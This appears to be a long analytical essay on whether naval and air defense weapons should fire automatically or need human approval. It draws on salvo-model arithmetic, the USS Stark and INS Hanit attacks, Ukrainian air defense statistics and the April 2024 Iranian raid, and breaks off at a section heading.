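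In other cases, the computer's extra interceptions don't keep a ship in action. If three hits put a single ship out of action, the four leakers expected in automatic mode are enough, as are the 13.6 expected in manual mode. But Hughes stresses that sinking a ship takes two to four times as many hits as putting it out of action, so the computer's 9.6 extra interceptions might still keep the ship afloat.

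These comparisons use averages. *A Stochastic Salvo Model for Naval Surface Combat*, which adds chance to Hughes's equations, warns that the average number of surviving ships can be highly misleading about the likely result. If the interceptors succeed or fail independently, the ship in the last example has about a one in five chance of taking fewer than three hits in automatic mode. It has no chance of doing so in manual mode, because the crew never engages 12 of the missiles.

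The chances change again if the interceptors tend to succeed or fail together, perhaps because the attacker can jam them all. In the extreme case, there would be an 80 percent chance that no missile got through and a 20 percent chance that all 20 did, though the average would still be four. Armstrong found in *A verification study of the stochastic salvo combat model* that the model became less accurate when the missiles' results were linked like this.

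The choice of model matters too. *Modeling Large-Scale Adversarial Swarm Engagements using Optimal Control* (2026) estimates how many defending drones are needed against a swarm of 50 attackers. In one scenario, three versions of the model give 21, about 52 and about 65. The version that gives 21 still counts the influence of drones that have already been destroyed.

Hughes acknowledged the limits of such calculations. One of the studies he reviews tested simple combat models against 14 battles from the two world wars. The models reproduced the results well when the analyst already knew which ships had fired, for how long and how accurately, but they had almost no power to predict a battle. Likewise, the calculation for a raid of 20 shows which inputs matter, but a commander cannot use it to determine the raid size at which to change modes.

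### Who bears each risk

The weight of ten leakers per false engagement is the one input that experiments can't measure. One way to set it is to count deaths. If a false engagement kills a crew of two and each leaker kills 0.2 people on average, one false engagement kills as many people as ten leakers. If the aircraft is an airliner with 200 people aboard, the weight is 1,000, and automatic mode is never the better choice at the error rates in the example. If the missiles carry chemical warheads and each leaker kills 20 people, the weight for the two-person crew falls to 0.1.

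Total deaths don't show how the risk is shared. Suppose 10,000 people live in the defended area and a raid of 20 is certain. Manual control lets through 9.6 extra missiles, which kill about 1.9 people, so each resident's risk of death rises by about 0.02 percentage points. Automatic mode causes 0.15 extra false engagements, which kill 0.3 aircrew on average, so the risk to each person flying past rises by 1.5 percentage points. Someone who gives priority to the people facing the greatest individual risk would therefore choose manual control, even though automatic mode causes fewer deaths.

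There are other reasons to weigh the two kinds of death differently, though none of them shows by how much. In a friendly-fire incident the defense itself kills someone, while a leaker is a missile the enemy fired, and many people think it is worse to kill than to fail to prevent a death. Allies may also be quicker to withdraw their aircraft after friendly fire than after an enemy hit. But aircrew are usually volunteers who have accepted some danger, while the people under the missiles may be civilians who have not.

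The people who choose the mode may also be closer to one group than to the other. The Air Force's takeover of Patriot's engagement authority in 2003 protected aircrew, including its own, but if more missiles had come, it would mostly have endangered the soldiers and civilians the batteries defended. An organization that would be blamed for one kind of error has a reason to give that error more weight, though this doesn't make the Air Force's decision wrong.

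A commander who chooses a mode implies a weight even without setting one, and stating that weight lets other people object to it. With the original inputs, manual control is the better choice only if a false engagement is at least as bad as 64p leakers, where p is the probability of a raid of 20. If that probability is one in two, a commander who stays in manual is treating one false engagement as at least as bad as 32 leakers.

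Sometimes one mode is better without having to weigh leakers against false engagements. Atkinson and Kress measure leakers and interceptors used separately, and reject a firing plan only if another does better on both. The same method works for leakers and false engagements, with a tie allowed on one of them. Against five missiles, both modes let one through, but manual control causes fewer false engagements, so it is better however much one values an aircrew. Against 20 missiles with ample interceptors, each mode is better on one measure, and the commander has to choose. But if an overloaded crew fires at friendly aircraft as often as the computer would, manual control lets 13.6 missiles through instead of four without sparing any aircrew.

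## Two warships hit while their automatic defenses were held back

Holding automation back can also be dangerous against only one or two missiles, if the crew recognizes them too late. In 1987, two missiles hit the American frigate USS Stark and killed 37 sailors. In 2006, a single missile hit the Israeli corvette INS Hanit and killed four. A crew could have handled the number of missiles in either attack. Both ships carried weapons that could fire automatically, but neither ship had them in a state that allowed it.

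### What happened aboard the Stark

On May 17, 1987, during the Iran-Iraq War, the Stark was patrolling the central Persian Gulf when an Iraqi Mirage jet fired two Exocets at it, missiles that skim the sea at about 270 m/s. The pilot apparently mistook the ship for an Iranian one. The ship's last defense was Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that shoots at missiles within about a mile. Its manual mode is really semi-automatic, because the system signals when to fire but an operator must trigger the gun.

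Three days later the captain, Glenn Brindel, told reporters that the gun was normally in manual mode because in automatic it might shoot at harmless low-flying aircraft. He also said the crew was switching it to automatic when the first missile hit, according to the Los Angeles Times article *No Time to Fire, U.S. Skipper Says*.

The official investigation, which the Department of the Navy (2018) released with its opinions blacked out, contradicts Brindel. It found that Phalanx was in standby throughout the attack and that nobody had switched it even to manual mode. It also found that Brindel was in his cabin until the first missile hit, although he had told reporters he was in the command center. The investigators' account is more reliable than his because they took sworn evidence from the crew and compared it with radio recordings.

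The timeline below is theirs, except for the distances at which the jet fired. Those come from Navy Matters' blog post *USS Stark Lessons* (2025), which takes them from a 1997 book about the attack.

| Local time | The jet and its missiles | Aboard the Stark |
|---|---|---|
| 20:50 | Approaching from the northwest | The Phalanx operator leaves for the toilet and is still away when the missiles hit |
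| 21:03 | 80 km away | A petty officer asks to radio a warning, and the officer in charge says to wait |
| 21:05 | Turns toward the ship at 60 km | Nobody notices the turn |
| 21:07 | Fires the first missile at 42 km | A lookout reports a bright light, which the crew takes for a ship. The officer in charge notices the turn and sends for the captain |
| 21:08 | Fires the second missile at 29 km | The crew radios two warnings and arms the decoy launchers |
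| 21:09 | Both missiles hit, 20 to 30 seconds apart | The lookout's "missile inbound" call reaches the command center but not the officer in charge |

The first missile was in the air for about two and a half minutes. A Navy spokesman quoted in Thompson's *Frigate's weapons turned off?* said Phalanx could fire within five seconds if it was "energized" but would need five to six minutes if it was off. An operator could probably have switched Phalanx from standby to automatic after the launch, but nobody was at the controls. The ensign sent to take over the weapons console at 21:07 first had to ask the ship's second-in-command to get out of the chair.

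The ship's electronic warfare system, which detects hostile radars, could also have warned the crew. According to a 1988 article from the U.S. Naval Institute, its operator had turned off the audible missile alarm and later explained that it went off too easily and distracted from other work. Parasuraman and Riley describe this response to false alarms. It is the clearest sign of distrust in automation aboard the ship, although it involved a warning device and not the gun.

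Three days before the attack, the crew of another American ship, the destroyer USS Coontz, prepared to defend it without automatic fire. When an Iraqi Mirage came within 39 miles, they asked the pilot to identify the aircraft, turned the ship so its weapons could aim at the jet, put a missile on the launcher and armed the decoys. The jet never turned toward the ship.

### Whether automatic mode would have saved the Stark

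Automatic mode would have helped only if the gun could point at the missiles. Phalanx was mounted toward the stern and could not fire within about 30 degrees of the bow on either side. The investigators put the missiles' approach at 30 degrees left of the bow, the edge of that blind zone. Darwin (1988), an engineer with the Naval Sea Systems Command, gives about 35 degrees for the first missile, five degrees outside it. A right turn of 20 degrees would have put the missiles clearly within the gun's field of fire, but the ship held the same course for the 11 minutes from the first radar detection of the jet to the second hit.

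The gun may not have worked properly either. It had intermittently failed one of its tests because of a badly connected wire in its elevation circuit. The crew had last fired it on March 22, so its monthly calibration firing was overdue. Brindel had not reported the fault, partly because an officer had told him the gun would still work in an emergency mode. The U.S. Naval Institute article found no evidence that the gun was out of action.

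A working Phalanx would have had about five seconds to destroy each missile, since an Exocet covers the last 1.4 km in that time. It would have had time to deal with them one after the other, because they hit 25 seconds apart, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iraq Claims Stark Violated War Zone, Pentagon Says* (1987). In January 2024, a Phalanx did destroy a Houthi missile that had come within a nautical mile of the destroyer USS Gravely, as Ziezulewicz (2024) reported in *A Houthi missile got within a nautical mile of USS Gravely on Tuesday*. But that was 37 years later, and the firing mode is not known.

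According to the U.S. Naval Institute article, Phalanx might have stopped both missiles if the crew had put it in automatic and turned the ship broadside. A House committee report quoted in Time's *Those Who Cannot Remember the Past…* (2012) concluded that nothing the crew could have done would have ruled out a hit, though several steps would have made one less likely. Switching Phalanx to automatic without taking other steps would therefore have given the ship a chance, but perhaps a poor one. Stopping only one missile might still have saved many lives, though it is unclear which one did more harm. The Naval Institute article attributes the casualties to the second missile, which exploded. The Navy's investigators found that the first did more damage, even though its warhead failed, because it carried burning propellant deeper into the ship.

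Navy Matters objects that automatic mode would not have endangered the jet, because the gun had a range of about 1,500 yards and the jet was 15 or 20 nautical miles away. The crew had expected the jet to pass four nautical miles from the ship, still about five times the gun's range. So Brindel's reason does not explain why the gun stayed off that night.

Keeping Phalanx out of automatic mode makes more sense as a standing practice, because Iraqi aircraft flew over American warships every day. Industry sources quoted in the Los Angeles Times article *Navy Investigators Focusing on Stark's Failure to Detect Missile* said a crew could set the gun to respond only to objects moving as fast as a missile. That would have protected helicopters and slow aircraft, but a low-flying jet can match an Exocet's speed. Leaving the gun in automatic for months would therefore have put some pilots at risk.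 Switching it to automatic at 21:05, when the jet turned toward the ship, would have endangered only aircraft that came within a mile during the next four minutes, and the Navy's published findings mention none.

Manual mode might also have been enough. Pentagon sources told the newspaper that the gun's radar should have sounded an alarm even in manual. They were puzzled that it had not, because they still believed Brindel's account that the gun was in that mode. After an alarm, an alert operator with a track on the screen could have fired, although with only seconds to do it. The attack on the Stark is evidence against leaving a last-ditch weapon in standby with nobody beside it, but it offers little evidence about whether a person should have to approve each shot.

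### Conflicting explanations for the Hanit

On July 14, 2006, early in Israel's war with the Lebanese armed movement Hezbollah, the Hanit was about 16 km off Beirut. Hezbollah fired at least two C-802s, Chinese-designed anti-ship missiles that Iran also makes. One flew over the Hanit and sank a merchant ship. Another hit the Hanit near its helicopter deck. The Hanit carried Barak interceptor missiles, a Phalanx gun, decoys and jammers.

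The navy's first explanation was the danger to friendly aircraft. A day after the attack, Greenberg reported in *Inquiry* that the ship had a system that could automatically intercept any approaching missile or aircraft, and that the navy had left it off because many Israeli planes were in the area. Navy sources said it would have been on if they had known Hezbollah had such missiles.

A fuller inquiry under Brigadier General Nir Maor reported that November. Greenberg writes in *Ship crew didn't realize missile threat* that an officer had switched off some of the defenses about an hour before the attack without telling the ship's commander. The crew also had not told the commander about a fault in one of the main radars. A later U.S. Naval Institute article says that the commander had "apparently" turned systems off because of Israeli air activity, but Maor's version is more credible because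 it rests on months of investigation. The military also acted on Maor's version. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Halutz wont oust Navy officers*, the electronics officer who had deactivated Barak lost the post and could no longer serve on ships.

Both explanations may be partly true, since the officer could have known of the navy's worry about its own planes. But The Jerusalem Post's *Intel. flaw to blame in INS Hanit attack* reports a different motive, with senior officers saying they had deactivated Barak because they did not know Hezbollah had such missiles. The press also talked of "service interoperability issues", which might mean trouble telling the air force's planes from targets, but DefenceTalk's *Committee* notes that nothing official confirmed it.

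### Whether automatic mode would have saved the Hanit

The most detailed technical analysis is Carlson's *Attack on INS Hanit*, written for a series of naval wargames. Carlson concluded from photographs of the damage that the missile came from directly astern. From that direction, the ship's superstructure would have blocked Phalanx in any mode. Barak would have had a "fleeting chance", but only in automatic.

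The missile took less than a minute to cover 16 km, and the ship would have detected it some time after launch. An alert crew might have had time for one approval, but this crew was sitting down to dinner and expected no missiles. Carlson does not show why semi-automatic fire would have been too slow, so that claim rests on one analyst's judgment.

Barak's chance of hitting the missile is also uncertain. The Washington Examiner's *Don't Blame the Ship* repeats a claim that Barak intercepted more than 95 percent of targets in simulations and live tests. Those tests presumably used working radars and targets that the system had time to engage, whereas the Hanit had a faulty radar and a missile coming from behind.

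The navy's chief, David Ben Ba'ashat, went further and said that the missile would have hit even with everything switched on. He pointed out that two other ships had detected it and mistaken it for Israeli aircraft. But The Jerusalem Post reported that the Maor panel thought the attack should have been thwarted. Ben Ba'ashat had an interest in calling the hit unavoidable, because that would mean his navy's mistakes had not caused four deaths.

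His argument is strongest against semi-automatic mode, because a crew that took the missile for a friendly jet would not have approved a shot. In automatic mode, Barak would have fired unless its software had made the same mistake or somebody had entered the track as friendly. But if a missile and a returning jet looked alike to the crews of two ships, a system ready to fire at one might also have fired at the other. The same evidence therefore suggests that automatic fire would have endangered the many Israeli pilots flying nearby.

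### Distrust of the machine, or belief that nothing was coming

A crew may keep a weapon off because they expect it to shoot at the wrong target, or because they don't expect an attack. Better software or training could reduce distrust of the weapon, but only better intelligence, or more willingness to believe it, would help a crew that wrongly expects no attack.

The two reasons are linked because automatic mode is worthwhile only if an attack is likely enough to justify the risk to friendly aircraft. An officer who sees no chance of an attack will leave the weapon off even if the software almost never makes mistakes.

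That seems to describe the Hanit. Navy sources said they would have accepted the risk to aircraft if they had known about the missiles. But the navy was partly to blame for not knowing. Military Intelligence said it had told the navy about the missiles in 2003, and on the morning of the attack an officer raised the possibility that Hezbollah had them. The Jerusalem Post reports that senior officers on the ship called the threat "imaginary and groundless".

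Distrust is harder to rule out aboard the Stark. Captains in the Gulf had reason to fear a mistaken shot. In 1988 Brindel told a reporter that an American ship had nearly shot down an Iranian airliner around 1985, after a surveillance plane passed on false information. He said the Navy drilled the episode into every commander there. The Navy could not immediately confirm this. If it happened, it happened because people received bad information, and it had nothing to do with Phalanx.

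The ship's other defenses suggest that complacency mattered more. The decoy launchers were unarmed until the last moments, although decoys can't shoot down a friendly aircraft. The machine guns were unloaded, and nobody told the captain when the jet appeared on the ship's own radar. The officer in charge gave "little or no credence" to the idea that the Iraqi pilot might attack. American surveillance crews had labeled the jet "assumed friendly". The admiral who later disciplined the officers accepted that the attack had come from a source thought unlikely to be hostile, which the Los Angeles Times' *Attack on Stark Ends 2 Careers* lists among the reasons for sparing them a court-martial. But briefings had warned the ship that an indiscriminate attack was a significant danger, and Brindel had attended one of these briefings the day before.

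### The ships that were never attacked

Neither case can show how much harm holding automation back does on average, because navies investigate the ships that are hit. According to the Navy spokesman, every American ship in the Gulf was on the same alert level as the Stark, at which crews typically left their weapons unenergized. In the nine months before the attack, Iraqi aircraft flew 330 missions of this type and struck 40 ships. Many American patrols must have passed without incident with the gun off, and nobody held an inquiry into them.

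If nearly every ship keeps its gun off, investigators will almost always find the gun off on a ship that is hit, even if turning it on would have made no difference. Showing that it mattered would require a comparison with ships attacked while the gun was in automatic, and no such comparison exists for either navy. The benefits of caution are just as hard to see, because a pilot who flies low past a frigate won't know whether its gun would have shot them down in automatic mode.

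The two attacks show that a weapon held back in quiet hours can still be off when a missile arrives, even if the crew has minutes to turn it on. To measure how often that matters, a navy would need to record the weapon's mode on every patrol, including uneventful ones, and every time the software would have fired at a friendly aircraft.

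## Whether recent mass attacks outran the crews

On the night of July 9, 2025, Russia sent 728 attack drones and 13 missiles into Ukraine, most of them toward Kyiv. CSIS's *The New Salvo War*, a brief from a Washington think tank, calls this the largest combined attack of the war up to then. The total for the night isn't enough to show whether the attack exceeded what the crews could handle, because it doesn't include how many crews there were or when the drones and missiles arrived.

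### What a night's total hides

The average rate at which the 728 drones arrived does not by itself show that crews were overloaded. If the drones arrived evenly over eight hours, one came about every 40 seconds. The captain of the USS Carney put the time for one engagement at 20 seconds or less. At 20 seconds each, a single crew could in theory order all 728 engagements in about four hours. No real crew could do this, because no crew can see or reach all of Ukraine and drones take longer to identify.

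The same crew would need less than four and a half minutes to order engagements against all 13 missiles. The crew would have no trouble if the missiles came hours apart, but if they all came down on one battery within a minute, it could order only three engagements, and the battery would not fire at the other ten. Thirteen missiles can therefore overwhelm a battery on a night when most drone crews have little to do.

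Drones can also bunch together. If 200 crews shared the 728 drones equally, each would get fewer than four. But if 40 of them crossed a two-crew sector in ten minutes, each crew would have 30 seconds per drone while crews elsewhere waited. CSIS writes that Russia tries to create such moments with overlapping flight paths, staggered timing and a mix of drones and missiles. Even if the two crews missed 30 of their 40 drones, the share stopped nationwide would fall by only about four percentage points.

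Ukraine's nightly reports give the number of weapons launched, weapons stopped and places hit. They don't give the number of crews on duty or of targets that crews saw but had no time to engage, so any judgment about overload has to be indirect.

### Whether bigger raids get a bigger share through

Under the overload formula from queueing theory, the share of attackers that gets through rises with the size of the raid once the crews are at full capacity. If attackers get through mainly because of gaps in radar coverage, the share should stay about the same regardless of raid size. The Ukrainian Air Force's counts for five nights allow a rough, indirect test of whether the crews were overloaded.

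| Night | Drones launched | Drones stopped | Missiles launched | Missiles stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 7, 2025 | 805 | 747 (93%) | 13 of various types | 4 |
| November 7, 2026 | Not compared | Not compared | 36 ballistic | 4 |
| December 1, 2026 | More than 100 | Not compared | 36 cruise, 4 ballistic | 23 cruise |
| December 5, 2026 | 123 | 92 (75%) | 25 cruise, unknown number of ballistic | 25 cruise |
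| December 6, 2026 | 127 | 117 (92%) | None listed | None listed |

In these raids, the type of drone seems to have mattered more than the number. The September raid reported by the news agency PTI had more than six times as many drones as the raid of December 6, 2026, described in УНН's *росія атакувала Україну 127 дронами* (2026), but almost the same share got past the defense, 7 percent in September and 8 percent in December. The defense did much worse on the night of December 5, against about as many drones as on December 6. According to h.ua's *Росія атакувала Україну 123 безпілотниками та 25 крилатими ракетами Х-101* (2026), 105 of the 123 drones that night were jet-powered, and the defense stopped 73 of those. It stopped essentially all of the slower ones, though the preliminary figures list one more slow drone stopped than launched.

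This comparison has weaknesses. Both sides changed their equipment in the 15 months between the first raid and the last. The September total also included decoys, which make a raid look larger and its success rate lower. "Stopped" includes drones that Ukraine jammed. One jammer can divert several drones without anybody ordering a shot at each, so crews didn't necessarily complete 747 engagements to stop 747 drones.

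CSIS, however, found a pattern consistent with overload. The average large Russian attack grew from about 100 weapons in 2022 to nearly 300 in 2025, while the hit rate of Shaheds, the cheap, Iranian-designed attack drones that make up most of these raids, rose from under 10 percent to about 20 percent. But CSIS also points out that Russia had begun flying the drones higher, through gaps in radar coverage and near the limits of short-range weapons. In the September raid, which was larger than the July one, 56 of 805 drones, or 7 percent, hit targets. That is well below the CSIS average, so the size of the attacks alone does not explain the rise.

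The defense may have been able to stop only about 25 cruise missiles in a night. On December 1, it stopped 23 of 36, according to NV's *Ukrainian Air Force confirms 23 cruise missiles neutralized* (2026). Four days later it stopped 25 of 25. But such a limit could come from the number of interceptors as easily as from the crews, and different flight routes could explain the difference between the two nights without any limit.

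Later raids were larger still. As of June 2026, Russia's record was 948 drones on March 24, according to Meduza (2026). The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the attack also included 34 missiles and continued into daylight. Spread over 24 hours, 948 drones is about 40 an hour, fewer than on July 9 if that raid lasted eight hours. Stretching out an attack gives each crew more time per drone but keeps people at their posts longer.

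Ukraine has sent even more drones at Russia, which said on November 16, 2026, that it had shot down 1,336 in one attack. The Associated Press's *Russia says its defenses intercepted over 1,300 Ukrainian drones* (2026) quotes Moscow's mayor as saying that about 600 flew toward the Moscow region. Defenders shot down most of those far from the city and 191 on the approach, so the crews closest to Moscow dealt with a small part of the 1,336.

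Russia did not publish how many drones got through. In ABC News' *Russia fends off swarms of Ukrainian drones a day* (2026), Thomas Withington of the Royal United Services Institute, a London think tank, gives a rule of thumb that 10 percent of drones get through. If that held, about 150 got through that night. Withington says drones get through because the defenses were not designed to cover the whole country or to stop drones, and because Ukraine has learned how the defenses work. According to the article, the drones also fly very low, which makes them harder for radar to spot. Operator workload is not among these explanations. But the rule of thumb assumes that the share getting through is constant, so it can't show that the share is constant.

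### How Ukraine added people instead

Ukraine's defense against slow drones is the best evidence that human control can keep up with a mass attack. Ukraine assigned more people to the task. Mobile fire groups drive to the drones' expected routes and shoot at them with guns, while other crews fly small interceptor drones into them. Zoria (2026), in *Ukraine's sky has two kinds of threats now*, reports that together these crews intercept most slow drones.

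The interceptor crews grew quickly. They flew nearly 55 percent more sorties in March 2026 than in February, and by May they had destroyed more than 3,500 drones, according to *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026). In December, Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Mykhailo Drapatyi, said that the defense stopped 95 to 100 percent of ordinary Shaheds and that these were "no longer a problem for us" (Fenbert, 2026, *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says*).

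Crews that work in parallel multiply the number of engagements, and a slow drone on a long flight may also pass several crews in turn. If each crew it passes has a chance p of stopping it, and the chances are independent, then:

share getting through = (1 − p)^number of crews passed

If each crew has a 40 percent chance of hitting a drone, 8 percent of drones get past five crews and about 3 percent get past seven. The defense can therefore stop most drones even though each crew misses more often than it hits. Extra crews help less when something such as fog affects all of them at once, and Drapatyi said that the rate depends on the weather.

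Adding crews would have helped much less if each had needed permission from a distant headquarters. sUAS News' *How Ukraine Hacked Air Defense* (2026) describes how Ukraine's inherited Soviet system failed in early 2022. Radar data went to a command center, which sent back orders. Under jamming and heavy attack, some units waited for radio calls that never came. Captains and majors began to decide for themselves, using radar feeds, volunteer observers and later live drone video. According to the article, reaction times fell from minutes to seconds.

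That account is thinly sourced. It names no unit or witness and ends with a link to a drone maker. It also attributes an average interception rate of 91 percent since mid-2024 to faster decisions, but that period begins about two years after the change, when Ukraine also had new weapons. The basic story is still plausible because it matches Hawley's complaint about permission to fire in 2003 and the U.S. Army's decision to exempt short-range weapons from the chain of approvals. Where the radio call causes the delay, a commander can remove it by giving authority to a person closer to the target, without giving it to a computer.

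### Jet-powered drones and the six-second problem

Russia responded with faster drones. Harasym and colleagues count about 350 jet-powered drones launched in June 2026 and 1,500 in July, and by September the monthly total was 2,730. They fly at around 400 km/h, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defense intercepted more than 4,700 air targets in September* (2026). Katola reports in *Ukraine's new interceptor drone moves toward mass production* (2026) that the faster drones can cut a mobile fire group's reaction time from about a minute to as little as six seconds.

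That is a surprisingly large drop, since the jets are only a little more than twice as fast as a drone flying at 50 m/s. A fixed delay could account for it. Suppose a group first learns of a drone when it is 4.9 km away and then needs 38 seconds to get the warning, find the drone and aim:

time left to react = distance / speed − fixed delay

The slow drone takes 98 seconds to arrive and leaves the group 60 seconds. A jet drone flying at 111 m/s takes 44 seconds and leaves it six seconds. The distance and delay are invented to fit the two reported times, but whenever preparation takes up much of the available time, doubling the attacker's speed can remove nearly all of the rest.

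Six seconds is less than the nine the Carney's crew needed at its fastest. A gunner who already knows a jet drone is coming can skip some of the ship's steps, but would still have very little time for judgment. Jet drones are the clearest recent case of attackers moving faster than people can respond. Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine spent three years learning to catch Russian drones*, says the jets are turning the war into a contest over reaction time.

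It is weaker evidence against manual reversion, because a group that aims its gun by hand has no automatic mode to switch off and would need a different gun to get one.

Besides the gunners' reaction time, the speed of interceptor drones was also a problem. For example, an interceptor flying at 300 km/h that starts 5 km behind a drone flying at 180 km/h catches it in two and a half minutes. If the target is a jet drone flying at 400 km/h, the same interceptor falls further behind, however quickly its pilot launched it. It can then attack only from ahead or the side, and gets fewer chances. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine also says that Russia sends the jets in small groups to different regions, which makes coverage harder. On December 5, two of them reached Zakarpattia, the westernmost region, according to h.ua.

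Ukraine's fighter pilots took over some of the interceptions. Drapatyi said that F-16s shoot down 40 percent of the jet drones that Ukraine downs, and that the fighters are short of air-to-air missiles. If pilots are returning with no missiles left, more missiles would help them more than quicker decisions would, though Drapatyi did not say how often that happens.

How much the defense improved is uncertain. President Volodymyr Zelensky said it stopped about 55 percent of the jets launched in September, and Drapatyi put the December rate at 80 percent. A rise of that size in under three months, with people still flying the fighters and interceptors, would show that human crews can adapt to a faster threat, much as RAND's crews did in the 1950s. But the ministry's September count lists 1,935 jet-powered Shaheds stopped, which would be 71 percent of the 2,730 launched, and the rate on December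 5 was 70 percent. If the ministry's count is right, the defense may have improved little.

### Four out of 36 ballistic missiles

Ballistic missiles get through far more often than drones. On the night of November 7, 2026, Russia fired 36 and Ukraine stopped four, according to 24 Канал's *Сбить удалось лишь 4* (2026). Zelensky attributed this to a critical shortage of Patriot interceptors.

The longer record is similar. 24 Канал's *Українська ППО збила лише 8% російської балістики за три місяці* (2026) reports a Kyiv Post analysis that found Ukraine stopped 26 of an estimated 331 ballistic and hypersonic missiles between September and late November. The count of 26 looks slightly low. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence listed 16 for September, and its *Ukrainian air defense intercepted more than 8,000 air targets in October* (2026) lists 12 more. Adding the four from November 7 makes at least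 32, or about 10 percent of the estimate, so around nine in ten got through by either count.

These totals don't show whether the defense ran short of interceptors or crew time, because either shortage could end with four missiles stopped and 32 getting through. If each interceptor has an 80 percent chance of success, as in the earlier examples, the defense probably engaged about five of the 36 missiles to stop four. Perhaps only five interceptors were ready, in which case automatic mode would have stopped no more missiles. Or perhaps there were plenty of interceptors but the crews had time for only five shots. A computer that engaged the other 31 missiles would then have stopped about 25 of them.

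Outside evidence favors a missile shortage as the explanation. In April Yuriy Ihnat, the Ukrainian Air Force's spokesman, told a Ukrainian channel that "we desperately need more missiles for the Patriot systems", the only systems that reliably stop ballistic missiles, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Ihnat again described a severe shortage in October, in NV's *Russia capable of launching 300 ballistic missiles at Ukraine monthly* (2026). In November, after Russia had fired 165 missiles in a week, Zelensky was still asking Washington to release Patriot missiles that allies had paid for (Terajima, 2026, *Zelensky says US delays on Patriot missiles are 'difficult to understand'*).

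These officials want more interceptors, so they have a reason to stress the shortage, and they would gain little by announcing that their crews could not keep up. But they have given the same explanation for months, and Russia's rate of fire makes it credible. Axe (2026), in *How can Ukraine defend against 190 ballistic missiles a month?*, puts Russia's upper limit at 190 a month, while Ihnat puts it at 300. Even at the lower figure, Ukraine would need 190 interceptors a month if it fired one at each missile, and 380 if it fired two.

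Other causes probably added to the losses. *Why Are Russian Ballistic Missiles So Hard for Ukraine to Stop?*, published by the Ukrainian government outlet UNITED24 Media, points to more sophisticated Russian missiles as well as limited stocks of interceptors. A missile that maneuvers late can evade an interceptor that the crew fired in time. A Patriot battery also protects only a limited area, so a missile aimed elsewhere gets past it whatever the crew does. The published counts don't show how many missiles got through for each of these reasons.

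Results from small attacks would help to settle the question. Crews should not be overloaded when only a few missiles come, as on December 1, when Russia fired four, but a shortage of interceptors or gaps in coverage would remain. If Ukraine published the number of missiles and ready interceptors at each battery, analysts could compare nights when crews had no interceptors left with nights when they had interceptors but not enough time to fire them.

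Ukraine's reports on these raids omit the firing mode, which would also matter. American crews typically engage ballistic missiles in automatic mode. If Ukrainian Patriot crews do the same, nobody had to approve each shot on November 7, and slow approval cannot explain why 32 missiles got through. A unit with very few interceptors might instead prefer semi-automatic mode, so that an officer could save the last ones for missiles heading toward a power station or a hospital. The crew would then be using manual control to ration interceptors, not necessarily because it distrusted the software.

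### The Iranian attacks

On April 13, 2024, Iran launched more than 200 drones and cruise missiles and about 120 ballistic missiles at Israel. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Drones and Mass Salvo Attacks* uses interviews with American personnel who took part to describe the night. It is unusually informative about workload because it follows individual fighter jet crews.

American planners divided the drones' likely routes into three corridors with four fighters in each. At the start, a crew had about 20 targets on its radar display. The drones flew low and no faster than a car, so the crew had to check that each target was not a car. They looked for nearby roads on a moving map and for headlights through an infrared sensor, and only then began the steps to fire. The flash from each missile temporarily blinded pilots wearing night-vision goggles.

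Even so, the jets ran out of missiles within 20 minutes. Eight F-15Es carried eight missiles each and four F-16s carried six each, for a total of 88 missiles against more than 200 targets. An F-15E crew that fired all eight in 20 minutes averaged one shot every two and a half minutes. At that pace, with enough missiles, it could have fired at all 20 targets in 50 minutes. A drone flying at 50 m/s covers 150 km in that time, a small part of the flight from Iran to Israel.

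So these crews ran out of missiles before they reached the limit of their attention. They also gained time when drones got past them by turning around, catching up and starting again, or by passing the tracks to jets arriving with full loads. A ground battery cannot do this, and nobody can do it against a ballistic missile. The work still wore people out, and one participant described being "exhausted" after firing all of a jet's missiles in less than 15 minutes and then directing the next layer of the defense.

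The American garrison at Al Tanf, near the Syrian border, relied on a ground system with an even tighter limit. Its short-range interceptor, Coyote, had two missiles on its launcher, and the operator had to fire both at a single target to have a good enough chance of a hit. Reloading took about 45 minutes, so a second drone arriving within that time would have got past the Coyote however quickly the operator decided. The system also would not work if it detected a friendly aircraft's transponder nearby. This protected pilots without requiring anyone to approve a shot, but fighters had to stay more than ten miles away for the weapon to be usable.

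Coordination was a further weakness on April 13. The American services could not share data easily and used different terms and even different units of distance. Israel did not let its pilots use the same radio frequency as coalition pilots. In these conditions, two crews can spend time on the same target while another goes unwatched, so an average per crew overstates the capacity available. In its account, the institute does not say how often crews duplicated work in this way, or in which mode the crews of the Patriots and other systems fired at the ballistic missiles.

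Iran's later attacks on Israel relied much more on ballistic missiles, with roughly 200 in one evening in October 2024 and more than 500 over the 12-day war of June 2025. These attacks would test crew capacity better than a stream of slow drones, but only with figures for each battery and each minute. Launch totals from Israel and the 2026 war in the Gulf, like those from Ukraine, don't provide that detail. They also include missiles that defenders deliberately let fall on open ground, which should not be counted as failures by crews or interceptors.

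The Philadelphia Inquirer reported in April 2026 that Ukraine feared the Gulf war with Iran was using up the American-made air defenses it needed. If so, some of the missiles that reached Ukrainian cities that autumn got through because interceptors had been fired months earlier in the Gulf, and switching a Ukrainian battery to automatic mode would not have replaced them.

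## Whether human approval prevents mistaken shots

When interceptors are scarce, the choice of firing mode depends mainly on how many friendly aircraft manual control spares. The example of a 20-missile raid assumed that a crew would fire at a friendly aircraft a quarter as often as the computer. That ratio was invented, and there is little evidence for any particular figure. But investigators have published detailed accounts of some mistaken shots that people ordered, which help show when a crew is likely to catch an error.

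### Four tests for a safety layer

A safety layer is a safeguard that stops some accidents which other safeguards let through. Human approval works as one only if it passes four tests:

1. The person has time to act on a doubt before the last useful shot.
2. The person has information that does not share the machine's errors.
3. People do in practice reject bad targets.
4. Requiring approval does not create a danger as large as the one it removes.

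Bode and Watts set overlapping conditions for "meaningful" human control. They want operators to understand how the system chooses targets, its known weaknesses, and the situation around them, and to be able to question its choices. They would write these conditions into international law. A commander choosing a firing mode also needs to know whether such control prevents accidents, and how many.

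The benefit depends on a multiplication:

chance of a mistaken shot = chance the software mislabels a friendly aircraft × chance the crew approves the mislabeled target

Suppose the software mislabels one friendly aircraft in 1,000 as hostile, and a crew with its own sources of information wrongly approves firing on one in ten of those. Human approval then cuts the risk to each friendly aircraft from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000. Improving the software is unlikely to reduce the risk as much with so little effort.

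### The case for approval

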